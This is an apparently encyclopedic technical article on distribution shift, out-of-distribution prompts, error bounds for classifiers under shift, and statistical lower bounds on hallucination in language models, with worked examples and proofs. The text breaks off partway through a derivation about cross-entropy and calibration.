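# Distribution shift and out-of-distribution prompts as a cause of errors in classifiers and language models

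## What it means for a prompt to be out of distribution

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a machine-learning model's training data and the distribution of the inputs it receives in use. Researchers have long studied it as a cause of error. A model that reads X-rays well in one hospital may do badly in another with different scanners and patients, and a language model that answers common questions correctly may invent the answer to an uncommon one. A single prompt is out of distribution (OOD) if it is absent from, or very improbable under, the distribution of training prompts.

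### Classifiers, language models and the same-distribution assumption

A classifier takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of labels. A spam filter, for instance, takes an email x and returns a label y, either "spam" or "legitimate". Its developers train it on correctly labeled emails, adjusting it until its labels mostly match the correct ones. Its error rate is the share of emails it labels wrongly, so the rate depends on which emails arrive and how often.

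Given a prompt c, a language model assigns a probability p̂(r | c) to every possible response r and generates its response by sampling from those probabilities. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) divide the plausible responses to each prompt into valid responses and errors. A hallucination is an error that is a plausible falsehood. The model's error rate is the sum of μ(c) · p̂(r | c) over all pairs of a prompt and an erroneous response, where μ is the distribution of prompts in training. If users send prompts from a different distribution, ν, then ν(c) replaces μ(c), and the error rate can change even though the model has not.

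Most theory assumes that μ and ν are the same. Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that this assumption often fails in deployment.

"Out of distribution" is harder to define for language models because they have more than one training distribution. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text of a very large corpus, and the result is a base model. In post-training, developers usually fine-tune the base model on prompts paired with good responses. They then often show raters two responses to the same prompt and train the model towards the kind the raters prefer. Each stage has its own collection of prompts.

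### Three kinds of shift

Researchers classify distribution shifts by what changes and what stays fixed. For example, a company might train a spam filter on one year's email and use it the next year.

Under covariate shift, the frequency of inputs, p(x), changes, but the correct answer to each input, p(y | x), stays the same. Suppose a company with a spam filter opens an office in Brazil, and Portuguese messages go from almost none of its mail to a third. The filter should still block fake invoices and let real ones through, but it was trained on very few messages in Portuguese.

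Label shift is a change in the proportions of the labels, p(y), while the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y), stays the same. Suppose half the training mail is spam, and the word "prize" occurs in 30% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail. A message containing "prize" is then spam with probability 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.005), or about 97%. If a large spam network shuts down and spam falls to 5% of mail, with the remaining spam worded as before, that probability falls to 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.0095), or about 61%. If the filter still deletes every message containing the word, about four in ten of the messages it deletes are legitimate.

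Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), which means that the correct answer for the same input changes. For example, staff who once signed up for a supplier's newsletter tire of it and start reporting it as spam, so the correct label for the same text is now the opposite of last year's. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, mentions words that used to signal a negative opinion and then became slang for something good. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, use the question of which team Lionel Messi plays for. A model with training data from before 2023 may still favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami, even though the prompt is very familiar. Distribution shift can therefore cause an error on a prompt that is not out of distribution.

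Real shifts seldom fit only one of these types. The Brazilian office probably receives a different share of spam as well as email in a different language. Zhao treats the three names as diagnostic terms that guarantee nothing, so calling a change covariate shift is useful only if p(y | x) is stable, which someone has to check.

### Four properties that go by one name

Researchers use the term "out of distribution" (OOD) more loosely for single prompts. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, argue that the term is used ambiguously, and that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. They propose separating several types of dataset. For prompts, the term can refer to at least four different properties.

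Most long prompts never occurred word for word in the training data, so a prompt's absence from the data is only weak evidence that the model will make an error. It matters more whether anything in the data determines the answer. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, contrast a comparison such as 572 < 120523, which a model can get right by learning the rule, with the claim that a person named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday, which cannot be worked out from any rule. The missing mass is the probability that the next draw from a distribution is something absent from the sample so far. It can be large even when training and use have the same distribution, so a prompt can be new to a model without any distribution shift.

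Rare prompts occurred in training, but seldom. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, while another person's may appear only in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues observe that large models seldom err on facts repeated as often as Einstein's birthday. Rarity is a matter of degree, so calling a rare prompt out of distribution requires choosing a threshold. Rarity also depends on who is using the model. A question that made up one in a billion training prompts might make up a tenth of the prompts at a specialised medical service, where its density ratio, ν(c) / μ(c), would be a hundred million.

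Other prompts resemble a familiar question but have a different right answer. Most people would say that lead is heavier than feathers, but a pound of each weighs the same. Kalai and colleagues use the question about a pound of each as their example of an OOD prompt, one that may be unlikely in the training data and may draw a wrong answer from some models. The example is slightly odd because the riddle is old, and a corpus that covers much of the web probably contains it many times. A model trained on such a corpus would more likely go wrong when comparing two pounds of feathers with one pound of lead, by repeating the familiar answer that they weigh the same.

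Finally, a prompt may rest on a false premise. Kalai and Vempala give the opening "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which no list of names can truthfully complete. An honest continuation would retract the opening, but they note that one such as "actually never mind, I have no idea" is unlikely when the training data contain no such retractions. Prompts with false premises can also be common, though, such as the question of why people use only 10% of their brains.

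By the strict definition, whether a prompt is out of distribution depends only on its probability under μ. Very rare prompts qualify, but unseen prompts qualify only if they are also improbable. The prompts about feathers and elves qualify if their wording or content is improbable in training, whether or not they are traps.

### Why the boundary is hard to draw

The developers of a small classifier can look through its training set, but when a model is trained on much of the web, even people who have the corpus struggle to name something that is clearly outside it. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary as blurry for this reason. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids the problem by training a toy model from scratch, letter by letter, on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain no typos, so typos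 are out of distribution for this model, which few people could claim about a commercial chatbot. The experimenters then control how many typos the model meets by putting one into a chosen percentage of the words.

Outsiders usually cannot see the pretraining corpus. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a training distribution fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if only summary statistics or an unrepresentative part are available, and unobservable if there is no sample. Pretraining data for proprietary models are mostly partially observable or unobservable. Zhao points out that a model can therefore look robust on a benchmark merely because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

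Wang and colleagues also define OOD relative to the stage of training, so that an input is OOD for a given stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data. A coding request in an unusual format may be common in the pretraining data but unlikely in the fine-tuning data, so calling it OOD is incomplete without naming the distribution. If the model fails on such a request, it has failed to follow an instruction, and more facts about code would not help.

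Even with full access to a corpus, nobody would know the true distribution of text it was drawn from, because a corpus is only a sample. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, give this as the reason that anyone quantifying a shift in prompts must use a stand-in for the true distribution.

### Four ways to estimate distance

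The commonest stand-in is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens u₁, …, u_N it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁) ).

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) use perplexity to estimate how unlike the training data a text is, because the data are typically unavailable. They assume that a model which fits its training data reasonably well gives low probability to text unlike that data. They checked this on OLMo, a family of models with a public pretraining corpus called Dolma, and found that a statement's perplexity correlated strongly with how often its pieces occur in Dolma.

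That evidence is decent, but it covers only one model family and short factual statements. Seegmiller and Preum found that perplexity worked less well on real prompts. Using conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million user queries, they compared the prompts used for fine-tuning with prompts from later periods, other groups of users and other places. Perplexity stayed close to its value for randomly drawn pairs of samples, while other measures showed large changes. They suspect that, after so much pretraining, the model assigns high perplexity to few prompts.

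A text can also have low perplexity because it is predictable rather than familiar. In *SOL*, Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) replaced a growing share of a text sample with copies of a single text, and the sample's perplexity under a fixed reference model improved. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) reports that among 12 trained text generators, good perplexity scores were associated with fluency but not with closeness to the real data. Perplexity is not a substitute for accuracy either. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), the saved version of a model that was most accurate on OOD data had one of the worst perplexities on that data. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, note that the broader approach of flagging low-probability inputs is intuitive but has failed with deep networks.

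A second approach measures the angle between a new prompt's embedding and those of known prompts. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, so that texts the model treats alike get similar lists. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, attribute this method's success with large models to the way their embeddings spread out in all directions, whereas those of smaller, older models such as BERT bunch together, which makes the angles less informative. Seegmiller and Preum use an embedding-based version for whole collections, the Δ-score, which is the probability that a random new prompt is more representative of the training prompts than a random training prompt is. A score of 0.5 means no shift, and lower scores mean more shift.

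Embeddings contain only the features the model learned to represent. *Position*, a critique of detectors built on supervised classifiers, describes a cat-or-dog classifier that confidently mislabels an aeroplane, because the features that separate cats from dogs may not show that the picture contains neither. Many methods also lose information by averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a text. Kornhardt and colleagues point out that two texts with the same average then look identical, even if their vectors are spread differently.

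MAUVE compares two collections of texts, so it can't be used to judge a single prompt. It turns each text into an embedding and clusters the embeddings from both collections together. It then represents each collection as a histogram showing the share of its texts in each cluster. MAUVE blends the two histograms in varying proportions and computes how far each one diverges from the blend. These divergences form a curve, and the score is the area under it. A score near 1 means the collections overlap almost entirely, and a score near 0 means they hardly overlap. Seegmiller and Preum obtained scores of 0.96 for random pairs of samples, 0.61 between user groups, 0.54 across time and 0.05 between places.

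Kornhardt and colleagues show that a MAUVE score depends on the number of texts and clusters, and that under the standard setting it had not settled even with 5,000 texts. The score also depends on the embedding. If the embedding is the model's internal state at the last token, MAUVE misses random changes near the start of a text. With averaged embeddings, MAUVE detects those changes, but the score is already close to zero when stray marker tokens make up 10% of the text, so it can't be used to distinguish moderate damage from severe damage. The score also doesn't show why two sets of texts differ. Seegmiller and Preum kept only conversations classified as English, but one of the Paris prompts they print is in French, so language may account for part of the distance between places. MAUVE doesn't measure harm to performance either. The user groups were the closest of the three by MAUVE, but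 models still lost most of their comparisons there.

The most direct method is to count how often each n-gram (a run of n consecutive tokens) of a prompt occurs in the training corpus. Haller and colleagues did this with a search tool for Dolma, an open corpus, and reached the same conclusions as with perplexity. Counting is impossible for most commercial models because their corpora aren't available, and it makes a question look new if the corpus contains it only in other words.

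All four methods examine only the prompt, so they cannot detect concept shift, since last year's question about Messi and this year's are the same string. They are also weak on near-copies of familiar prompts. Changing "a pound" to "two pounds" in the riddle changes the correct reply, but it leaves most n-grams intact and probably moves the perplexity and the embedding very little.

### Calibration

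A prompt's distance from the training data is different from the model's confidence in its response. The standard illustration of calibration is a weather forecaster, from a 1982 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they announce a 30% chance, and likewise for every other probability. This is a weak requirement, since, as Kalai and Vempala note, a forecaster who announces the yearly average every morning is calibrated but not very useful.

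Calibration also holds only for a particular distribution. A spam filter that gave messages containing the word "prize" a 97% chance of being spam was calibrated on those messages when half of all mail was spam. After spam fell to 5% of mail, the same filter was badly overconfident about them.

Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to the pieces of information a language model generates. Those it generates with a probability of about one in a million should, on average, appear about once in a million in natural text. Kalai and colleagues need only a weaker version, which checks a single probability threshold, and they write the gap as δ.

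Pretraining tends to produce calibration as a by-product. It penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each training text. If raising or lowering all the model's high probabilities together would reduce that penalty, training still has an easy improvement to make. Post-training pursues other goals, such as responses that raters prefer, and these goals do nothing to preserve calibration. OpenAI's plots fit this account, showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so after it. Kalai and Vempala interpret this as giving up some calibration to reduce hallucinations. However, the plots cover only multiple-choice questions with four possible answers, and calibration is harder to test on free text.

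The pretraining penalty weights each prompt by μ(c), its frequency in training, so a prompt with μ(c) near zero adds almost nothing to the total. Any calibration from pretraining therefore applies to prompts drawn from μ. On a prompt far outside μ, a model can be wrong with any degree of confidence and barely increase the penalty.

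## What theory says about classifier error under shift

A short identity shows how a classifier's error rate depends on the mix of inputs. Let e(x) be the probability that a fixed classifier gives input x the wrong label. Its error rate is err_μ = Σ μ(x) · e(x) under the training distribution and err_ν = Σ ν(x) · e(x) in use. Multiplying and dividing each term of the second sum by μ(x) gives

err_ν = Σ μ(x) · w(x) · e(x), with w(x) = ν(x) / μ(x).

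Error in use is therefore training error with each input reweighted by its density ratio, w(x). "Training error" here means the error rate over all of μ, which can be much higher than the error on the examples the developers trained on. The identity holds only if the correct answers stay the same, as they do under covariate shift, so that e(x) has one value for both distributions. Every input that occurs in use must also have some probability in training, because otherwise w(x) divides by zero.

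Suppose the company with the spam filter moves most of its business to Brazil, and the shares of English and Portuguese mail swap:

| Language | Share in training | Share in use | Density ratio | Error within the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 95% | 5% | 1/19 | 1% |
| Portuguese | 5% | 95% | 19 | 21% |

In training, the filter's error was 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21% = 2%. After the move it is 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 21% = 20%, ten times as high, although the filter hasn't changed. It was already weak on Portuguese messages, which made up 5% of the training mail but just over half of the mistakes. If the company had measured the error for each language separately, it could have predicted the 20% before moving.

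That only works for groups that someone has thought to separate and that are common enough to measure. If Portuguese made up one message in 100,000, a test set of 10,000 messages would have about a 90% chance of containing none.

### Two limits for a fixed classifier

Even without the error for each group, there are limits to how far the overall error can move. The change in error is Σ (ν(x) − μ(x)) · e(x), and e(x) always lies between 0 and 1. The sum is therefore largest if the classifier is wrong on every input that has become more common and right on all the others. In that case it equals the total variation distance, TV(μ, ν), so

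|err_ν − err_μ| ≤ TV(μ, ν).

The second limit is a multiple. If no input has a density ratio above W, then

err_ν ≤ W · err_μ.

For the spam filter, the total variation distance is 0.90 and W is 19, so the first limit is 92% and the second is 38%. The actual error was 20%. Neither limit can be tightened without knowing which messages the filter gets wrong. A filter that was perfect on English and wrong on 40% of Portuguese mail would also have a training error of 2%, and its error in use would be exactly 38%. A filter that was perfect on English and always wrong on Portuguese would go from 5% error to 95%, the full 90-point increase that the first limit allows.

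Which limit is more useful depends on the shift. If 1% of the new mail is in a script absent from training and the rest is unchanged, W is infinite, but the total variation distance is only 0.01, so by the first limit the error rises by at most one percentage point. If a filter errs on one message in 100,000 and no kind of message becomes more than 50 times as common, the second limit keeps the error at or below one in 2,000, however large the total variation distance is. For a question with a density ratio of a hundred million, like the one at the specialised medical service, the second limit is useless unless the training error is almost zero.

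If the correct answers change as well as the inputs, the limit on error needs another term. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) prove that error in use is at most the sum of the training error, a distance between the two input distributions, and the average difference between the old and new correct labels. Their distance is twice the total variation distance, while lecture slides by Tian (2024) use the total variation distance itself.

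Ben-David and colleagues see two problems with this bound. It uses the total variation distance, which cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. That distance also counts every difference between the distributions, including those that could never affect the classifier.

### A distance that unlabeled data can reveal

Their solution counts only the differences that matter for the classifiers under consideration. Let H be the set of classifiers that a training procedure can choose from. Any two classifiers in H, h and h′, give different labels to some share of inputs. The HΔH-divergence, d(μ, ν), is twice the largest change in that share between training and use, over all pairs in H.

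For example, suppose each filter in H blocks messages with more than a set number of links, and only that number differs between filters. A filter that blocks above three links and one that blocks above eight disagree only on messages with four to eight links. The divergence is then twice the largest change in the share of mail within any such range. If all the mail switched from English to Portuguese but the distribution of link counts stayed the same, the total variation distance would be 1 and the divergence would be 0.

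The bound on the error in use of any classifier h in H is

err_ν(h) ≤ err_μ(h) + ½ d(μ, ν) + λ.

The first term is the training error, and the second is half the divergence, which never exceeds the total variation distance. The third term, λ, is the error of the best joint classifier, meaning the smallest value of err_μ + err_ν that any single member of H achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint classifier, so that err_μ(h*) + err_ν(h*) = λ. In use, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so err_ν(h) is at most err_ν(h*) plus their rate of disagreement in use. By the definition of the divergence, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement in training plus ½ d(μ, ν). In training, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most err_μ(h) + err_μ(h*). Combining these inequalities gives err_ν(h)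 ≤ err_μ(h) + ½ d(μ, ν) + λ.

Estimating the divergence takes only unlabeled inputs. A second classifier, called a discriminator, is trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If its error is ε, the estimate is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 if the discriminator does no better than chance and 2 if it is always right. Finite samples add a correction that shrinks as the samples grow. A more serious difficulty is that finding the best discriminator is computationally intractable in general, and a mediocre one makes the distributions look closer than they are.

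Ben-David and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews. They trained linear classifiers to tell positive from negative reviews of one type of product, then applied them to reviews of clothing. Error was higher when the product type was more distant from clothing. But for books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well above ½, the error rate of a coin toss. They say their curves are not meant as numerical proxies for the true error.

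A larger H may contain a better joint classifier, which lowers λ, but it also contains more pairs of classifiers that could disagree, which raises the divergence. If H contains every possible classifier, half the divergence equals the total variation distance. This is a problem when applying the bound to large neural networks, which can represent so many functions that the divergence may be close to its maximum.

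### Why λ needs labels from use

Computing λ requires the correct answers to inputs from use, because λ includes an error rate on those inputs. Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough labels to estimate it accurately wouldn't need to adapt an old classifier. They treat λ as negligible for reviews because a single classifier that gives positive words positive weights should work for any product. That's plausible for "excellent", but less so for "unpredictable", which is positive in a review of a thriller and negative in a review of a deep fryer.

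They also calculate how many labeled examples from deployment would make the old data redundant. With 1,600 word features and a distance chosen to resemble the review data, the number is about 3,130. Beyond that, their error bound is lowest when training ignores the old data, even if there is an unlimited amount of it.

Without any such labels, a learner can fail no matter how much data it has. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) show this in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* with a constructed example whose inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 1,999. The training data contains only odd numbers, for which the correct answer is always "no". The classifier is then used only on even numbers, for which the correct answer is always "yes". Each classifier in H outputs "yes" for numbers below some cutoff and "no" for the rest.

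Any range of numbers contains almost the same share of the odd numbers as of the even ones, so the divergence is tiny. This is also a covariate shift, since each number's correct answer stays the same. But a classifier that is perfect on the odd numbers must label everything from 1 upwards "no", so it is wrong on at least 999 of the 1,000 even numbers. The bound still holds because no cutoff does well on both sets, which makes λ 0.999.

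Now suppose the correct answer to every even number is "no". The learner sees the same data as before, labeled odd numbers and unlabeled even ones, but λ is now zero instead of almost one, so the learner cannot tell the two cases apart from the data. Whatever classifier it produces, the error rates in the two cases add up to 1, so in one of them the classifier is wrong at least half the time. This is the idea behind a theorem that, for every learning algorithm and any amount of data, some labeling of the inputs gives the algorithm an error of at least ½ with probability at least ½, even under covariate shift with a small divergence.

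A companion theorem reaches the same conclusion when λ is small and the divergence is large. A worst-case guarantee therefore needs both to be small, even under covariate shift. Zhao gives a simpler result for inputs that have zero probability in training but positive probability in use. If nothing constrains the correct labels for those inputs, two problems can agree on all the training data and have opposite labels on those inputs, so no learner can be right about both.

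The density-ratio identity suggests reweighting the training examples so that they resemble the inputs in use. The impossibility paper shows that this can help or hurt, and that the available data aren't enough to tell which. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is "yes" up to 0.7, "no" from 0.7 to 0.9 and "yes" above 0.9. Among classifiers with a single cutoff, the most accurate in training answers "yes" up to 0.7 and "no" above it. If all inputs in use lie above 0.9, it answers "no" to every one. Reweighting changes those answers to "yes", which makes them all right if the correct answer there is still "yes" and all wrong if it has changed to "no".

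The second case involves concept shift, so someone who was sure the shift was covariate shift could rule it out. Even then, Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the amount of data needed to adapt a classifier can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. This holds even under very strong assumptions about how the training data and the data met in use are related. In some settings, most of the data needed can be unlabeled inputs from use, which are often much cheaper to collect than labels.

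Another common remedy is to train the network's internal representation so that a discriminator cannot tell old inputs from new ones. Zhao warns that this can reduce the divergence while increasing λ, if the training discards information relevant to the labels. A developer who monitored only the divergence would then see an improvement even though λ had risen. Testable learning is a more cautious approach. Given labeled training data and unlabeled inputs from use, the learner must either produce a classifier with low error or reject the new inputs.

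### Upper bounds and actual errors

The impossibility theorems show that every learner fails on some problem, but not that a given classifier will fail on a given shift. The upper bounds don't show this either, since a high bound allows a high error without making one likely. The total variation distance can be 1 while the error stays at zero, for example if a filter has learned a rule that works equally well in both languages. Predicting failure would require a lower bound on error in use, and none of these inequalities gives a useful one when the distributions are far apart.

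The divergence and λ are the same whether a shift goes from A to B or from B to A, so the bound gives similar limits for two classifiers with similar training errors, even though their actual errors can differ greatly. In *Steer-to-Detect*, Liang and Li (2026) trained a detector of machine-written text on one language model's output and tested it on another's, holding false alarms at 1%. When trained on text from an older version of ChatGPT, the detector caught 83% of the text from an older version of Claude. In the opposite direction, it caught 99.98%. The detector trained on Claude's text did very well on both models' text, so λ must be small, and the bound had to be high enough in both directions to allow for the 17% of misses in the first.

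The divergence may still be useful for ranking shifts by severity. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this on small classifiers that detect visual concepts, such as "striped", from the internal activations of an image network. They made four collections of images around a synthetic task with coloured and textured shapes. One matched the task, two showed several shapes per image, and the fourth contained visually different patterns. For each pair of collections, they estimated the divergence with a discriminator and measured the error of classifiers trained on one collection and applied to the other. The correlation between the estimated divergence and the error was above 0.9.

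This is encouraging because the estimate required no concept labels from the task. But the four collections provide only 12 ordered pairs of different sets, all from one synthetic dataset, and the analysis assumes that λ is negligible. That assumption is reasonable when "striped" means the same thing in every image, but it removes the term that caused the failures in the impossibility theorems. The ranking was also imperfect. Detectors trained on the distant patterns labeled 77% of the concepts in the task correctly, compared with only 70% for detectors trained on one of the closer collections.

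### Confidence along a ray

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that a large class of neural networks become more confident, not less, on inputs far enough from the training data. Someone who cannot measure a classifier's error in use therefore cannot rely on its confidence to fall when inputs are unfamiliar.

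The theorem concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the whole network is an affine function, so the score for class k is f_k(x) = v_k · x + a_k, where v_k is a list of weights and a_k is a constant. The network thus divides the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own affine function. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in it stays inside it. A softmax then turns the scores into confidences, exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_r).

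Multiplying any input x by a growing number α moves it outwards along a ray from the origin. The ray can't return to a convex region after leaving it, and there are only finitely many regions, so it eventually stays in one. There, the score for each class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, a straight line in α. The class with the largest slope eventually overtakes the others, and its lead grows linearly with α. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, confidence in that class approaches 100%. For example, with two classes, equal constants and slopes that differ by 0.5, confidence is 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20.

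The argument works only if one class has a strictly steeper line than the rest. This is true for almost every x if no two classes have identical weights in the region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Dividing all scores by a constant "temperature", a common adjustment, can't solve the problem because the steepest class's lead still grows without limit, only more slowly.

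Images are a less clear case, because pixel values have a maximum, so a valid image can't be scaled indefinitely. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise until their networks' confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor needed ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28 for one trained on house numbers. The resulting inputs were no longer valid images, but at least 98.7% of them still received a confidence above 95% after their pixel values were forced back into the permitted range.

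The theorem shows that far along the ray, confidence depends on which line is steepest, whether or not any nearby training data supports the label. It doesn't show that the label is wrong. A picture of a seven is still a seven at twice the brightness, so a network that confidently labels it a seven is correct.

Not all classifiers become highly confident far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each training example's contribution to the class scores shrinks rapidly with its distance from the input. An input far from all the examples therefore gets scores close to zero and almost equal confidence in every class. A design change can give ReLU networks a similar safeguard. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class and proves that this class dominates the original ones far from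 the data.

The theorem does not apply directly to language models. Their inputs are sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which cannot be multiplied by a number. Most language models also rescale their activations at every layer, which removes the linearity that the proof depends on.

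## Lower bounds on generation error when prompts match the training data

The inequalities for classifiers give an upper bound on the error a shift can cause. Kalai and Vempala proved a lower bound on error for language models that applies even without a shift. A calibrated model must generate certain kinds of falsehood at about the rate at which true statements of the same kind appear exactly once in its training data, even if everything in that data is true.

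### The 2024 theorem on facts seen once

The theorem concerns arbitrary facts that can't be inferred from a general rule, such as what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday. Kalai and Vempala call any plausible statement of this kind a "factoid", whether it is true or false. The training data are n independent samples from a fixed distribution of documents, and each document states at most one factoid, which is always true. The trained model then generates documents without a prompt, and any false factoid in them is a hallucination.

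Two assumptions keep the model from guessing well. The first is that false factoids vastly outnumber true ones, since a person eats one lunch on a given day and could have eaten thousands of others. The second, called regularity, is that given the training data, all the factoids absent from it are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability. People who eat the same lunch every day violate regularity, because a model could learn their habits and hallucinate less about them.

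The missing mass here is the chance that the next document states a new fact. We can't observe it directly, but the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n, is a good estimate, called the Good-Turing estimator. If we remove one of the n training documents at random, its fact is missing from the other n − 1 exactly when that fact appears once in the full set. The estimate therefore equals, on average, the chance that the last of n documents contained a new fact. For large n, it is usually within a small multiple of 1/√n of the missing mass.

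The theorem also uses an exact measure of calibration for generated statements. The measure groups factoids by the probability the model gives them, then replaces the true probabilities within each group with their average. The model is calibrated if its probabilities equal these averages, and its miscalibration is the total variation distance between the two distributions. A model that gives every factoid the same probability is calibrated, because all factoids fall into one group and their average true probability equals the probability the model gives each one.

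With probability at least 99%, the hallucination rate of any model trained on such data is at least

(share of facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − 300 · (true factoids / false factoids) − 7/√n.

Suppose a model is trained on a million documents, half of them state a fact seen nowhere else, and there are a million false factoids for each true one. The last two terms then total 0.73 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates in at least 49.3% of its statements.

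The bound holds because a calibrated model has to give unseen factoids roughly the same total probability as they have in the source (the missing mass). Almost all unseen factoids are false and the model can't pick out the true ones, so almost all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

Kalai and Vempala also show that the lower bound can't be much higher. Their example is an algorithm that memorises the training facts and computes the share seen only once. It generates a random unseen factoid with that probability, and otherwise repeats a random fact from training. The algorithm would be useless as a language model, but it is close to calibrated and its hallucination rate never exceeds the share of facts seen once.

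The bound applies separately to each type of fact, so it predicts different hallucination rates for different types. Most remarks about lunch appear only once, but the title of a research article appears on its authors' web pages, in several indexes and in the papers that cite it. The missing mass for titles is therefore small, and there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Language models were nevertheless notorious for doing so. Kalai and Vempala's theorem does not explain this, and they suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause.

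### From generating to classifying

Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in 2026. Their theorem covers prompts, allows "I don't know" as a response and applies to errors of any kind, including spelling and counting errors. They prove it by reduction, showing that any language model can serve as a classifier and that a model that generates few errors must also classify well.

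The classification task, called the Is-It-Valid (IIV) problem, is to label a response to a given prompt as valid or an error. Half of the test pairs come from the training distribution, which the theorem assumes contains only valid responses. The other half pair a prompt drawn from μ with an error chosen uniformly at random from the errors for that prompt. For a question about someone's birthday, the classifier would see the right date half of the time and a random wrong date the other half.

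Let K be the smallest number of errors that any prompt has, and k the largest number of valid responses. The language model becomes a classifier by means of a threshold: label a response valid if p̂(r | c) > 1/K, and an error otherwise. For birthdays in a fixed format there are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, or about 0.27%. Writing err_iiv for the share of test pairs that this classifier labels wrongly, the theorem is

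err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − k/K − δ.

The last term is the miscalibration, δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of prompt-response pairs above the threshold. p̂(A) is the probability that the model's own response is above the threshold, and p(A) is the same probability for a response from the training distribution.

For example, suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Every date is then just below the threshold, so the classifier labels them all errors. It misclassifies only the correct date, which counts for half of the test, so err_iiv is exactly ½. With k = 1 and δ = 0, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%. The example also shows why the theorem has a factor of 2, since a generator with no information is wrong nearly always, about twice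 as often as a classifier with no information.

### The proof, above and below the threshold

The classifier mislabels errors above the threshold as valid and valid responses at or below it as errors. The proof compares each kind of mistake with the errors the model generates on the same side of the threshold.

Above the threshold, take any erroneous response r to a prompt c. It makes up μ(c) / (2|E_c|) of the IIV test, where |E_c| is the number of errors for that prompt. Since |E_c| is at least K, this is at most μ(c) / (2K). The model generates the same error with probability μ(c) · p̂(r | c), which is more than μ(c) / K because the response is above the threshold. So each such error adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error. Summing over all of them gives

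(errors generated above the threshold) ≥ 2 · (errors labeled valid).

Below the threshold, the comparison is indirect. Let B be the set of prompts and responses at or below it. Valid responses make up half of the IIV test, and the training distribution contains nothing else, so twice the share of valid responses labeled as errors is p(B). The model gives B almost the same probability, since p̂(B) differs from p(B) by exactly δ. Little of that probability can go to valid responses, because each prompt has at most k of them and each one in B has a probability of at most 1/K, for a total of at most k/K. The rest must go to errors:

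(errors generated below the threshold) ≥ 2 · (valid responses labeled errors) − k/K − δ.

Adding the two inequalities gives the theorem. The proof does not depend on the model's architecture or on whether the model generates text one word at a time.

Subtracting k/K makes the theorem useless for questions with few wrong answers. A true-or-false question has one valid response and one error, so k/K is 1 and the bound is never above zero.

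### Why pretraining makes δ small

The theorem gives a useful lower bound on a model's error only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues use a short calculation to show how minimising the cross-entropy loss, the penalty used in pretraining, pushes δ towards zero.

Imagine multiplying every probability above the threshold by a number s, then rescaling so that the probabilities for each prompt again add up to 1. Let a(c) be the total probability that the model gives to responses above the threshold for prompt c. The loss after this change is

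L(s) = L(1) − p(A) · log s + Σ μ(c) · log(s · a(c) + 1 − a(c)).

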